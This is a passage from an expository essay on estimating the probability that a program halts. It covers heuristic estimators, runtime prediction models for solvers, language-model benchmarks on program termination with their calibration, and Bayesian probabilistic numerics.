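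*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later proposed another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the rule that, before we run a program, the expected change in our credence is zero.

There has also been practical progress in a narrow area. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights by analysing the network's structure instead of running it on samples. For wide networks, this is substantially more efficient than sampling. The advantage could be greatest for rare events. Christiano and colleagues point out that telling a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) by sampling would take about 2^256 samples. Antihydra's halting probability is far smaller than either, so it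 could be estimated only by an argument about the program's structure.

### Structure that the model misses

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate may be wrong. The first is chance, because coin flips sometimes come out unusually. The model's probability accounts only for this reason. The second, which they call defeasibility, is that we may later notice a connection that changes the whole calculation.

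They illustrate this with primes. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect infinitely many twin primes. Correcting for known connections, mainly that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, raises the expected number by about 30% but doesn't change the conclusion. The same argument also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

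The same oversight would make our Goldbach calculation wrong if we applied it to odd numbers. Suppose a program tests odd numbers from 1,000,001 upward and halts at the first that is not a sum of two primes. The calculation again gives a halting probability below 10^(−1,100). But two odd primes add up to an even number, so one of the primes would have to be 2. For 1,000,001 the other would be 999,999, which is divisible by 3, so the program halts on the first number it tests.

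Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³. A number near z³ is a cube with probability about 1/(3z²). Summed over all x and y up to N, this gives about 0.29 × ln N expected solutions, which grows without limit, so under the model the program halts with probability 1. In fact it runs forever, because the equation is the case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Leonhard Euler handled in the eighteenth century. Under the model, the expected number of solutions with x and y up to a million is about four, and the chance of finding none is about 1.7%. A fruitless search of that size would therefore be only a mild warning that the model is wrong.

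Numerical evidence can mislead too. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first counterexample is 906,150,257, so a program checking each n in turn would confirm the claim more than 900 million times before it halted. A model that treats each number as a coin flip correctly predicts that the program will eventually halt, but gives only about a 1 in 40,000 chance that it takes so long. The delay comes from a slight bias in how the primes behave.

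Two long-standing conjectures outside number theory were also disproved in 2026. An OpenAI model used number theory to disprove Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes an expert as saying that number theory had much more to contribute to such questions than mathematicians had suspected. In July, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain polynomial maps can be reversed (described in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*). Belief in these conjectures did not rest on modelling a random process that drifts steadily away from a counterexample, so their failure is only weak evidence about Antihydra, but it is a reason not to treat decades of failed attempts to disprove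 a conjecture as proof of it.

### Allowing for a wrong model

We can include this risk by giving some probability ε to the possibility that the model is seriously wrong. If m is the model's probability of halting and q is the probability of halting if the model is wrong, our credence should be

(1 − ε)m + εq.

For Antihydra, m is about 10^(−28,723,042,565), so the first term is effectively zero and the credence is εq. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.01, it is 0.0001. Even if ε and q were each one in a million, the credence would be 10^(−12), which is far larger than m. Extending the simulation makes m smaller, but affects our credence only if it changes ε or q.

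Both of those numbers are judgements, but we can base them partly on the run. The counter is now above 2³⁷ and can fall by only 1 per rule step. To halt within the next 2³⁸ rule steps, at least five in six of the new values of h would have to be odd, and over any longer period more than two in three would. A hidden structure that made Antihydra halt would therefore have to produce an extreme imbalance after keeping odd and even almost perfectly balanced for 270 billion rule steps, which is a reason to keep q low. The exact match between starting digits and patterns of odd and even also rules out a simple bias of the kind that ruined the prime-pair argument. On this evidence, a credence of about 1 in 10,000 that Antihydra halts seems reasonable to me, though a figure ten times higher or lower could be defended.

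This caution helps under the log score, as it did when we mixed several tails. A credence of 0.0001 has a better expected score than the model's probability unless the true chance of a halt is below about 1 in 660 trillion.

For a machine that the model expects to halt, a long run matters more, because every trial without a halt is evidence against the model. Suppose we had known the five-state champion's rule and assigned a probability ε = 0.01 to a hidden structure that prevents remainder 2 from ever appearing. After 14 values without a halt, one value before the machine stopped, our credence in halting would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.25. With ε = 0.0001, it would still have been 0.97. In the search for cubes, an ε of 0.01 works well, since the credence in halting falls to about 0.03 after a search up to 10¹² without a solution.

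We can also test a model on predictions unrelated to halting. The Cryptid Space Needle halts if a certain growing sequence reaches a power of 2. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a computation in September 2026 followed the sequence for 100 million terms without finding one, and no term was divisible by 2 more than 25 times. For 100 million random numbers, we would expect the most times any one is divisible by 2 to be about 26 or 27, and it would be 25 or less about 22% of the time. The model passes this test, which is a reason to lower ε. The last term is about 94 million binary digits long, so the model's probability of a later halt is around 10^(−28,000,000). Because this is so small, our credence in a later halt depends almost entirely on ε and q.

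## Predicting from other programs: runtime models and language models

Few real programs follow rules simple enough to model as coin flips, but many resemble programs that people have run before. We can fit a runtime model to records of those runs and use it to estimate how long a particular program will take on a particular input. This gives us a survival function S(t) for that program and input instead of an average over a whole class. A language model can also predict directly from the code whether the program halts.

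### Fitting a runtime model

Most of this research concerns solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to hard combinatorial problems. A SAT solver, for example, looks for a way to set true/false variables that makes a logical formula true. Two formulas of the same size can take wildly different times. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, tested ways of predicting these times for 11 algorithms. The procedure goes like this:

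1. Run the solver on many problems, up to a time limit, and record the runtimes.
2. Describe each problem by a list of numbers called features. Hutter and colleagues use up to 138 for a SAT formula, starting with simple counts such as the number of variables. For two other kinds of problem, the features include the progress a solver makes in a trial run of a few seconds.
3. Take the logarithm of each runtime, because the times can differ by a factor of a million.
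4. Fit a model that predicts the log runtime from the features. The best overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data.
5. For a new problem, draw a bell curve around the predicted log runtime, with a width that reflects how uncertain the forest is. The area of the curve beyond log t is S(t).

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error of the predicted base-10 logarithm. An error of 0.47 means a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3.

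*GraphBench* (2025) includes almost 108,000 SAT formulas. It compares hand-made features with graph neural networks, which work directly from a diagram of which variables appear in which parts of the formula. The best network beat the hand-made features on Kissat, the winning solver of the 2024 SAT Competition, but only on formulas with up to 3,000 variables, because larger ones did not fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor.

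| Solver and problems | Prediction method | Error in log₁₀ runtime | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, one narrow set of problems | Random forest | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| MiniSat, SAT competition formulas | Random forest | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| Gurobi, a very mixed set | Random forest | 1.17 | 15 |
| Kissat, small formulas | Hand-made features | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Kissat, small formulas | Graph neural network | 0.51 | 3.2 |

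The first three rows come from Hutter and colleagues and the last two from *GraphBench*. The two groups use different solvers and problems, so comparing them does not show whether the field has improved since 2012. Within the first group, the error grows as the problems become more varied.

Suppose a model predicts that a program will take 10 seconds, and the program is still running after 1,000. That is 2 units above the prediction on a base-10 log scale. If the model's errors on that scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.47, only about one halting program in 100,000 would run this long. A starting credence of 0.5 that the program halts would fall to about 0.00001. With a standard deviation of 1.17, about 4.4% of halting programs would run this long, and the credence would fall only to 0.042.

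Those numbers depend on the far end of the bell curve, where the model has hardly any data. If the model badly underestimates the runtime of even one halting program in 1,000, S and the credence are both really about 0.001. Other uses of runtime models require less accuracy. Choosing the faster of two solvers, for example, requires only a rough idea of typical times. Hutter and colleagues recall that SATzilla, which picks a solver for each formula, won five medals at each of two SAT competitions even though its predictions were often wrong by a factor of ten.

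### Runs that we cut off

A run that reaches the time limit is called censored, and we know only that its true runtime is longer than the limit. How we handle censored runs can greatly change our estimate of the average runtime. Suppose four runs would take 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, and we stop each at 300. The geometric mean of the true runtimes is 316 seconds. If we drop the two unfinished runs, we get 32 seconds, and if we record them as finishing at the limit, we get 97. Most early work used the second method.

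Hutter and colleagues adapted a better one, which Schmee and Hahn had devised for simpler models:

1. Fit the model to the finished runs only.
2. For each censored run, take the model's bell curve and remove the part below the time limit.
3. Draw a runtime from what remains, and treat it as the missing value.
4. Refit the model with these values, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the predictions settle.

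To test it, they artificially cut off runs whose true runtimes they knew. With the same limit for every run, the new predictions were unbiased up to about twice the limit. They point out that a factor of two is small when runtimes vary by several orders of magnitude. Setting different limits for different problems gave much better predictions of long runtimes, because some of the training runs then lasted longer.

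All these methods assume that a censored run would eventually have finished. The bell curve puts all its probability on finite times, so it gives S(t) but not h, our starting credence that the program halts. If some runs would never end, we also have to estimate h, as the cure models do.

Researchers often avoid this difficulty through their choice of data. Some SAT solvers use local search, which starts from a guess, changes one variable at a time and stops when the formula is true. If no assignment makes the formula true, the search never succeeds. Hutter and colleagues tested these solvers only on formulas that have a solution, so their error figures for local search don't measure how well their models would recognise a run that will never succeed.

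Runtime models also fail on programs unlike those in the training data. A random forest averages runtimes from its training data, so it can never predict one longer than the longest of them. If we trained a forest on every four-state Turing machine that halts, its highest possible prediction would be 107 steps, but the longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870. Linear models can predict longer times, but not reliably. On one mixed set of problems, a linear method made a few predictions so extreme that its root mean squared error was 270 million orders of magnitude.

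### Heavy tails and restarts

Many solvers make random choices, so their runtimes on a single problem form a distribution. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, ran solvers 100 times on each of thousands of problems and compared how well four standard distributions fitted the runtimes. The lognormal, a bell curve over log runtime, fitted best on most of their seven data sets. A statistical test rejected the lognormal for at most 15.2% of the problems in any set, but rejected the exponential for every problem in two of the sets.

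Eggensperger and colleagues then trained a small neural network called DistNet to predict the parameters of the curve for a new problem. Training minimises the log score of the observed runtimes, so DistNet learns the curve's width as well as its centre. On one data set, DistNet did better with 16 runs per problem than random forests did with 100. But the experiments included only problems that the solver always finished within the time limit, which excludes the slowest cases, the ones that matter most for S(t).

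Some solvers' runtimes have much heavier tails than these. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and others studied the phenomenon in work from 2000 that Eggensperger and colleagues cite. An unlucky early guess can commit a solver to a huge part of the search space that contains no solution. Restarting with new random choices is then often quicker than continuing.

Suppose a solver finishes in 10 seconds half the time and otherwise needs a million. Its average runtime is about 500,000 seconds. If we restart it every 10 seconds, each attempt succeeds half the time, so we expect to need two attempts, or 20 seconds. In general, if T is the random runtime and we restart after time c,

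expected total time = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

The numerator is the average length of an attempt, and 1/P(T ≤ c) is the average number of attempts.

With an exponential tail, restarting makes no difference, because the formula gives the same total for every c. A solver that has run for an hour has the same expected remaining runtime as a new one. With the tail t^(−1/2), starting at t = 1, the average runtime without restarts is infinite. Restarting every 2.9 units of time reduces the average to 5.8 units.

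To choose the best c, we need to know the distribution. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman gave a schedule for the case where we don't. The lengths of the runs, in some fixed unit, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

These fifteen runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time in total. Luby and colleagues proved that the expected total time exceeds the best achievable by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time.

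Restarting helps with our own randomised searches, such as a search for a proof that the program halts, but an ordinary deterministic program would only repeat the same steps. If a proof exists and each attempt finds one with probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. For p = 1/2 and k = 20, that is about one in a million, so twenty failures would be strong evidence that no proof exists.

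But p differs from program to program, and we rarely know it. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of k failures in a row is 1/(k + 1), or about 5% for k = 20, so twenty failures are not very surprising even if a proof exists. The same uncertainty affects repeated answers from a language model.

### Predicting runtime from a description

Hand-made features exist only for problems that somebody has studied closely. A language model can work from the program's text instead. In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), Akhauri, Song and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 300 million parameters, to predict numerical results of running code, such as memory use or speed. On one collection of programming-contest submissions, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Across 24 programming languages,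 it averaged above 0.5. However, predictions can be ranked well and still be far from the true values.

General-purpose language models can estimate runtimes badly when they have no examples. Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, described machine-learning jobs to three language models and asked how long each would take. On 16 text-generation jobs, the open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B underestimated the times by 99% and 90% on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more accurate, but its average error was 4.5 times that of a random forest fitted to only 32 similar jobs.

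Five worked examples substantially reduced Claude's error on these jobs. They also reduced it on four of six other prediction tasks, but increased it on the other two. Even without examples, Claude had the lowest percentage error of any method on one type of training job. On two tasks that involved running language models, a standard regression method fitted to more than 100 past runs of each task had an average error 39% to 72% lower than Claude's with five examples.

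### Asking language models whether a program halts

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. In this competition, a program counts as terminating only if it halts on every possible input, and 65.6% of the programs do.

A model can answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If it answers "does not terminate", it must also provide a proof, in the form of a map of a path through the program that loops forever. A separate tool, UAutomizer, checks the map. The scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

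| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terminates | +2 | −32 |
| Does not terminate, with a valid proof | +1 | – |
| Does not terminate, without a valid proof | 0 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Always answering "terminates" would be right about two-thirds of the time and score about −22,600, before an adjustment that gives the competition's four categories equal weight.

Sultan and colleagues asked each model for 20 answers per program and scored them in two ways. The first uses a single answer chosen at random. The second draws ten answers, ignores any "unknown", and produces a verdict only if the rest all agree.

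| Model or tool | Score, single answer | Score, ten unanimous answers | Programs without unanimity | Valid proofs among correct "does not terminate" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – | – | – |
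| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – | – | – |

The highest possible score is 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the competition, behind PROTON. The two models probably used far more computation than the verification tools, which had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

The models were much better at judging whether a program terminates than at proving it. GPT-5's proofs all had the right format, so the ones that failed did so because of their content. The 41% may be slightly too low, because Sultan and colleagues used only one proof checker, while the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers does.

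The models did better when asked for a simpler kind of explanation. Sultan and colleagues gave them 40 short programs and asked for a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when each program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right on 87% of attempts, compared with 80% for the map. On 40 programs involving squares and products, it found the right condition 77% of the time.

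All five models did worse on longer programs. The programs for which GPT-5 correctly answered "terminates" averaged about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 13,500 for those where that answer was wrong. Length may not be the cause, since long programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 also failed on about 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once, mostly by answering that a program runs forever when it actually halts.

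*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller test on short Python programs. The team translated the programs from C and kept 115 that terminate and 115 that do not. To get credit for answering "does not terminate", a model also had to name an input on which the program was still running after 5 seconds. Always answering "terminates" would score 0.5.

| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted to show steps | Full reasoning |
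|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | – |

Without reasoning, the models did worse than a baseline that always gives the same answer, though a correct "does not terminate" could still be marked wrong if the model gave the wrong input. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B scored far higher than the CodeGen Team had expected for an undecidable problem. Both sets of programs come from public collections, so some of them might have been in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming the functions and variables in this Python test did not lower the scores, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

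Newer models have fixed some specific mistakes. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) describes a short program that takes two whole numbers, i and j, and repeats these rules while both are above 0:

- if i is less than j, swap them;
- if i is greater than j, set j equal to i;
- if they are equal, subtract 1 from i.

Starting from (2, 2), the pair becomes (1, 2), then (2, 1), then (2, 2) again, so the program runs forever. Seven of the 14 models tested got this wrong, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose explanation was that i keeps falling until it reaches 0. Claude Opus 4.7 got it right. A decider that stores past values would have found the loop in three passes with almost no computation, so it makes sense to run one before using a language model.

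The two methods also work well together. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (2026) cites a newer version of PROTON in which a language model proposes ranking functions, the decreasing quantities that prove a loop must end. A separate program can check each proposal, so a bad one wastes time but does not lead to a wrong answer.

### How confident a model must be to answer

The competition's scoring determines how high a credence should be before it is worth answering. Let c be the credence that the program terminates. The expected score for answering "terminates" is

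2c − 32(1 − c) = 34c − 32,

which is above 0 only if c is greater than 32/34, or about 0.941. Below that, "unknown" is better.

If a model's "terminates" answers were right 94% of the time, it would therefore lose an average of 0.04 points on each one. This helps explain why Qwen3-32B could reach 0.94 on the Python test and still score only 225 out of 4,079 with single answers on the longer C programs.

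For "does not terminate", the threshold also depends on the proof. Let d = 1 − c be the credence that the program does not terminate, and let v be the probability that the checker accepts the proof if the answer is right. The expected score is

vd − 16(1 − d),

so answering is worthwhile only if d is greater than 16/(16 + v). With a completely reliable proof (v = 1), the threshold is 16/17, again about 0.941. For GPT-5, v is about 0.414 on average and the threshold rises to 0.975. If the model cannot produce a valid proof at all, then v = 0 and it should never give this answer, however confident it is. GPT-5 should therefore answer "terminates" when its credence in termination is above 0.941, "does not terminate" when it is below 0.025, and "unknown" in between.

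A model that can run the checker itself can do better by answering "does not terminate" only after the checker accepts the proof. Without a valid proof, that answer earns 0 if it is right and −16 if it is wrong, so replacing it with "unknown" never lowers the score.

These thresholds apply only to this competition. Someone would need a much higher credence to install software in a pacemaker, but could accept a much lower one when deciding whether to wait another minute for a program. The competition score also provides little information about a model's exact credence, because 0.95 and 0.9999 lead to the same answer, whereas a proper scoring rule would score them differently.

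### Whether a share of votes is a probability

Language models usually return a verdict, but we need a probability. One way to estimate it is to ask the model ten times and use the share of "terminates" answers. If these shares were calibrated, requiring unanimity would be the right rule for the competition, since nine votes out of ten gives 0.9, below the threshold of 0.941.

But the share of votes estimates how often the model would give that answer if we kept asking, which can be very different from the probability that the answer is right. If a model always misreads a certain kind of loop, all of its votes will go to the same wrong answer.

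The published results show that GPT-5's mistakes repeat in this way. We can estimate from its accuracy scores and its rate of "unknown" answers that a single answer is wrong about 2% of the time. If these errors were independent, ten answers would disagree on about 18% of programs. They actually disagreed on 3%, so most of the errors must be concentrated in a small group of programs that GPT-5 repeatedly gets wrong.

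The same figures suggest that about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous verdicts are wrong, although the published scores are rounded, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. If the errors were independent, about one unanimous verdict in 10¹⁷ would be wrong. Asking the model ten times roughly halves its error rate, which is useful but a far smaller improvement than independent errors would give.

The odds calculation we used for deciders shows why more votes eventually stop helping. The competition's base rate of 65.6% gives starting odds of about 1.9 that a program terminates. Suppose the model votes unanimously for "terminates" on 95% of the programs that terminate, and that it always votes "terminates" on 2% of those that don't, however many times it votes. A unanimous vote for "terminates" then raises the odds to at most 1.9 × 0.95/0.02, or about 90, which is a credence of 0.989. Ten thousand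 unanimous votes would give the same credence as ten, because the model would still be wrong about that 2%.

I think GPT-5's high agreement shows only that its answers are consistent, though Sultan and colleagues take it as a sign that the model is well calibrated. To test calibration, we would need to group programs by their share of votes for termination and count how many in each group terminate. The unanimity rule hides the vote shares, because both a nine-to-one split and an even split become "unknown". If 80% of settled programs with nine out of ten votes for termination did terminate, our credence that the next such program terminates should be 0.8.

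Those counts would apply only to similar programs. Suppose a unanimous "terminates" is 97 times as likely for a program that terminates as for one that does not. For a program from the competition, the credence rises from 0.656 to 0.995. For a six-state holdout, which starts at about 0.03, the same vote would raise it only to 0.75. Even 0.75 is probably too high, because the factor of 97 would come from programs that people wrote, many of which standard tools can settle, whereas every decider has failed on the holdouts.

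## Uncertainty about numerical results: probabilistic numerics

Many long computations approximate a number, such as the area under a curve, in stages. Stopping one early leaves an approximate answer with an unknown error. Probabilistic numerics treats the exact answer as fixed but unknown, and uses each stage of the computation as data to produce a probability distribution over the answer. This distribution normally narrows as the computation continues. The uncertainty comes only from unfinished computation, as it does when we estimate the probability that a program halts.

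In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015), Hennig, Osborne and Girolami call for all numerical methods to report such distributions. They repeat a remark by the statistician Persi Diaconis that Henri Poincaré seems to have proposed the approach in the nineteenth century. Mahsereci and Karvonen's *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) traces the mathematics to Suldin around 1960 and Larkin in the 1970s, and credits Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising it in the late 1980s. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017), Cockayne, Oates and colleagues give a general definition of a Bayesian method as one that starts with a prior distribution over the unknown and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior.

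### Estimating an area

Suppose we want the area under a curve f between 0 and 1. We can compute the curve's height at any point but have no formula for the area. The trapezoidal rule divides the interval into n panels of equal width, computes the curve's height at the edges of each panel, joins these points on the curve with straight lines, and adds up the areas under the lines. It gives an estimate but no indication of the error.

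Bayesian quadrature adds a prior over curves. ("Quadrature" is an old word for finding areas.) A simple choice is Brownian motion, the path of a random walk with infinitely many tiny steps. The path starts at height 0, and its change in height over a distance d follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance d. If we know the heights at both edges of a panel, the average of the random paths between them is a straight line, so the posterior mean of the area is exactly the trapezoidal estimate.

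The posterior also has a spread. Take a panel of width w with known heights at its edges. At distances u and v from its left edge, the heights of the random path have covariance min(u, v) − uv/w. Integrating this over all u and v gives the variance of the panel's area:

w³/3 − w³/4 = w³/12.

The panels are independent once we know the heights at their edges, so n panels of width 1/n have a total variance of n × 1/(12n³) = 1/(12n²). The standard deviation is

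1/(√12 × n),

which is 0.029 for 10 panels and 0.0029 for 100.

The heights we computed do not appear in this formula. We can therefore work out the standard deviation before computing any heights, but it will be the same for a gentle curve as for a jagged one.

The curve f(x) = eˣ − 1 is very smooth, and the exact area under it is e − 2, or about 0.71828. The trapezoidal estimate is too high by 0.00143 with 10 panels and by 0.0000143 with 100. The standard deviation is 20 times the true error with 10 panels and about 200 times with 100. For a smooth curve, the error shrinks as 1/n² but the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/n, so the standard deviation overstates the error by a larger factor as panels are added. Hennig and colleagues show the same pattern for the curve exp(−sin²(3x) − x²).

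This affects any credence we take from the posterior. For example, with 100 panels the estimate of the area under eˣ − 1 is 0.71830, which is correct to four decimal places, but the posterior still gives a probability of 0.28 that the area is more than 0.72.

### Rescaling the prior

One remedy is to multiply the variance of the Brownian motion by a factor σ² estimated from the computed heights. This leaves the estimate of the area unchanged and multiplies its standard deviation by σ. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, compare two ways of choosing σ²:

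- Maximum likelihood chooses the value that makes the computed heights most probable. For equal panels between 0 and 1, this is the sum of the squared changes in height from one edge to the next.
- Cross-validation leaves out each height in turn, predicts it from the others, and divides the squared error by the variance the prior gives for it. The average of these ratios is σ².

They also propose "interior" cross-validation, which leaves the first and last points out of the average. The table shows all three applied to eˣ − 1.

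| Scale of the prior | Standard deviation, 10 panels | Divided by true error | Standard deviation, 100 panels | Divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.0289 | 20 | 0.00289 | 202 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0163 | 11 | 0.00052 | 36 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0075 | 5.3 | 0.000078 | 5.5 |
| Interior cross-validation | 0.0011 | 0.74 | 0.0000036 | 0.25 |

With ordinary cross-validation, the standard deviation shrinks at the same rate as the error, though it is still about five times too large. The rates match partly by luck. The last point has a neighbour on only one side, so it is much harder to predict than the others, and with 100 panels it accounts for 99.8% of σ².

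Interior cross-validation removes that point and makes the posterior overconfident, with an error of four standard deviations at 100 panels. Naslidnyk and colleagues prove that this method gives sensible error bars over a wider range of smoothness than the other two, but their result applies to the curve's height at single points, and we want the area under it. Because eˣ − 1 bends upward everywhere, the straight line is too high in every panel and the errors add up. Under the Brownian prior, errors in different panels are independent, so they would partly cancel.

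A smoother prior can improve the error estimates, but not for every function. Hennig and colleagues found that a very smooth prior gave much better error estimates than a Brownian prior on exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), but was strongly overconfident on a jagged curve drawn from the Brownian prior.

Some curves are smooth in one region and rough in another. *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (Weiland, Karvonen and Hennig, 2026) splits a region when separate priors for the two parts fit the computed heights well enough to justify the extra parameters. In an epidemic model with two unknown rates, almost all of the total came from a narrow curved ridge, and the method concentrated its 150 evaluations there.

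### Stopping when the posterior is narrow enough

A natural stopping rule is to keep adding evaluations until the posterior's standard deviation falls below a chosen tolerance. The next table shows where this rule stops for eˣ − 1 with a tolerance of 0.0001. For comparison, 38 panels are enough to bring the true error below that tolerance.

| Scale of the prior | Panels when the rule stops | True error at that point |
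|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 2,887 | 0.00000002 |
| Maximum likelihood | 299 | 0.0000016 |
| Cross-validation | 89 | 0.000018 |
| Interior cross-validation | 27 | 0.0002 |

The first three rules waste work, and the last stops too early.

Any rule of this kind can fail badly on a curve that the prior makes unlikely. Suppose we add a spike 100 units high and 0.001 wide to eˣ − 1, between two of the points used with 100 panels. The area rises by 0.05, but the computed heights don't change, so the posterior doesn't change either. With cross-validation, the true area is then about 640 standard deviations from the estimate.

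There is a guarantee that covers even this case. Mahsereci and Karvonen give the bound

error ≤ ‖f‖ × posterior standard deviation,

using the standard deviation of the prior fixed at 1. Here ‖f‖ measures how rough the curve is, and for the Brownian prior its square is the area under the squared slope. For eˣ − 1 it is about 1.8, so with 100 panels the error is at most 0.005. With the spike it is about 6,300 and the bound is 18, which is true but useless. In either case we have to know ‖f‖, and computing heights at finitely many points can never give us an upper limit on it.

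*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes systematic stopping rules for Bayesian quadrature as underdeveloped, with a few exceptions. For the related problem of finding the best value of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate, *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024) gives an algorithm that stops once its conditions for a satisfactory answer hold with high probability under its model of the function. The paper proves that the algorithm eventually stops under mild assumptions, but the answer is likely to be satisfactory only if the data follow the model.

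### Solving equations in stages

Much of scientific computing consists of solving large sets of linear equations. The work needed for an exact solution grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, so large problems often require a solver that improves an initial guess in repeated passes. A small example is

2x + y = 5
x + 2y = 4,

with the solution x = 2, y = 1. The Gauss–Seidel method uses the first equation to calculate x from the current y, then the second to calculate y from the new x, and repeats. Starting from y = 0, it gives y = 0.75, 0.9375, 0.984 and so on. Each pass divides the error in y by exactly 4.

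To make this solver probabilistic, we replace the guess y = 0 with a normal distribution that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and apply each pass to the whole distribution. The mean matches the ordinary solver's estimate at each pass, and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, then 0.0625. The true error is one standard deviation at the start and after every pass. If the starting distribution is calibrated over many problems, so are the later ones.

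*Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) proves that this works for practically every affine solver. A solver is affine if each pass multiplies the current values by fixed numbers and adds other fixed numbers. The only further requirement is that a pass leaves the exact solution unchanged.

Conjugate gradients, a popular and much faster method, is not affine. At each pass it chooses a new search direction based on the remaining error, so the directions depend on the unknown solution. The standard probabilistic version, BayesCG, calculates its posterior without accounting for this dependence, so the posterior is poorly calibrated.

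In *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024) measured the effect on 1,000 simulated prediction problems. They stopped the solver after five passes on each problem and recorded the percentile of the posterior at which the true value fell. For a calibrated method, these percentiles should be spread evenly. A test for evenness gave a p-value of 0.67 for Gauss–Seidel and 0.0084 for conjugate gradients. With conjugate gradients, the true values fell near the middle too often because the posteriors were too wide.

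One way to repair BayesCG is to use some of the computation to measure the error. An earlier method ran extra passes and used the size of their corrections to set the width of the posterior. The width was about right on average, but the ratio of the error to the width was the same on every problem, when it should vary if the posterior is calibrated. Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, multiply each extra correction by 1 + z, where z is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. In 10,000 simulations with 100 unknowns, this produced evenly spread percentiles as long as the extra passes continued to a strict enough tolerance. When they stopped sooner, the posterior was still overconfident.

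Adding noise makes the answer less accurate than the extra passes could have made it. Vyas and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy can be worthwhile when another calculation will use the answer. In a test where they inferred a property of a porous material from fluid-flow data, their method gave a wider distribution than ordinary conjugate gradients did, with more probability near the true value.

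### Computation-aware predictions

These solvers are most useful in Gaussian process regression, which uses measurements at some places to predict a quantity, such as temperature, at others. With n measurements, the method has to solve n equations in n unknowns. A computation-aware Gaussian process stops the solver early and widens its predictions to compensate:

reported variance = variance from limited data + variance from the unfinished solve.

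More measurements reduce the first term, and more passes reduce the second.

*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a method that can fit up to 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Just storing the full table of coefficients for that many points would take about 26 terabytes.

Calibrated solvers used to be slow, but affine tracing makes faster ones easier to build by automatically converting the ordinary code of an affine solver into a probabilistic version. Hegde and colleagues applied it to multigrid, a fast affine method that uses a coarser version of the problem to correct the detailed one. On 36,450 global temperature readings, the multigrid solver's prediction error fell much faster than with Gauss–Seidel or conjugate gradients. The error levelled off after the first few passes, however, and conjugate gradients reached similar accuracy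 by the end of the experiment.

### What carries over to halting

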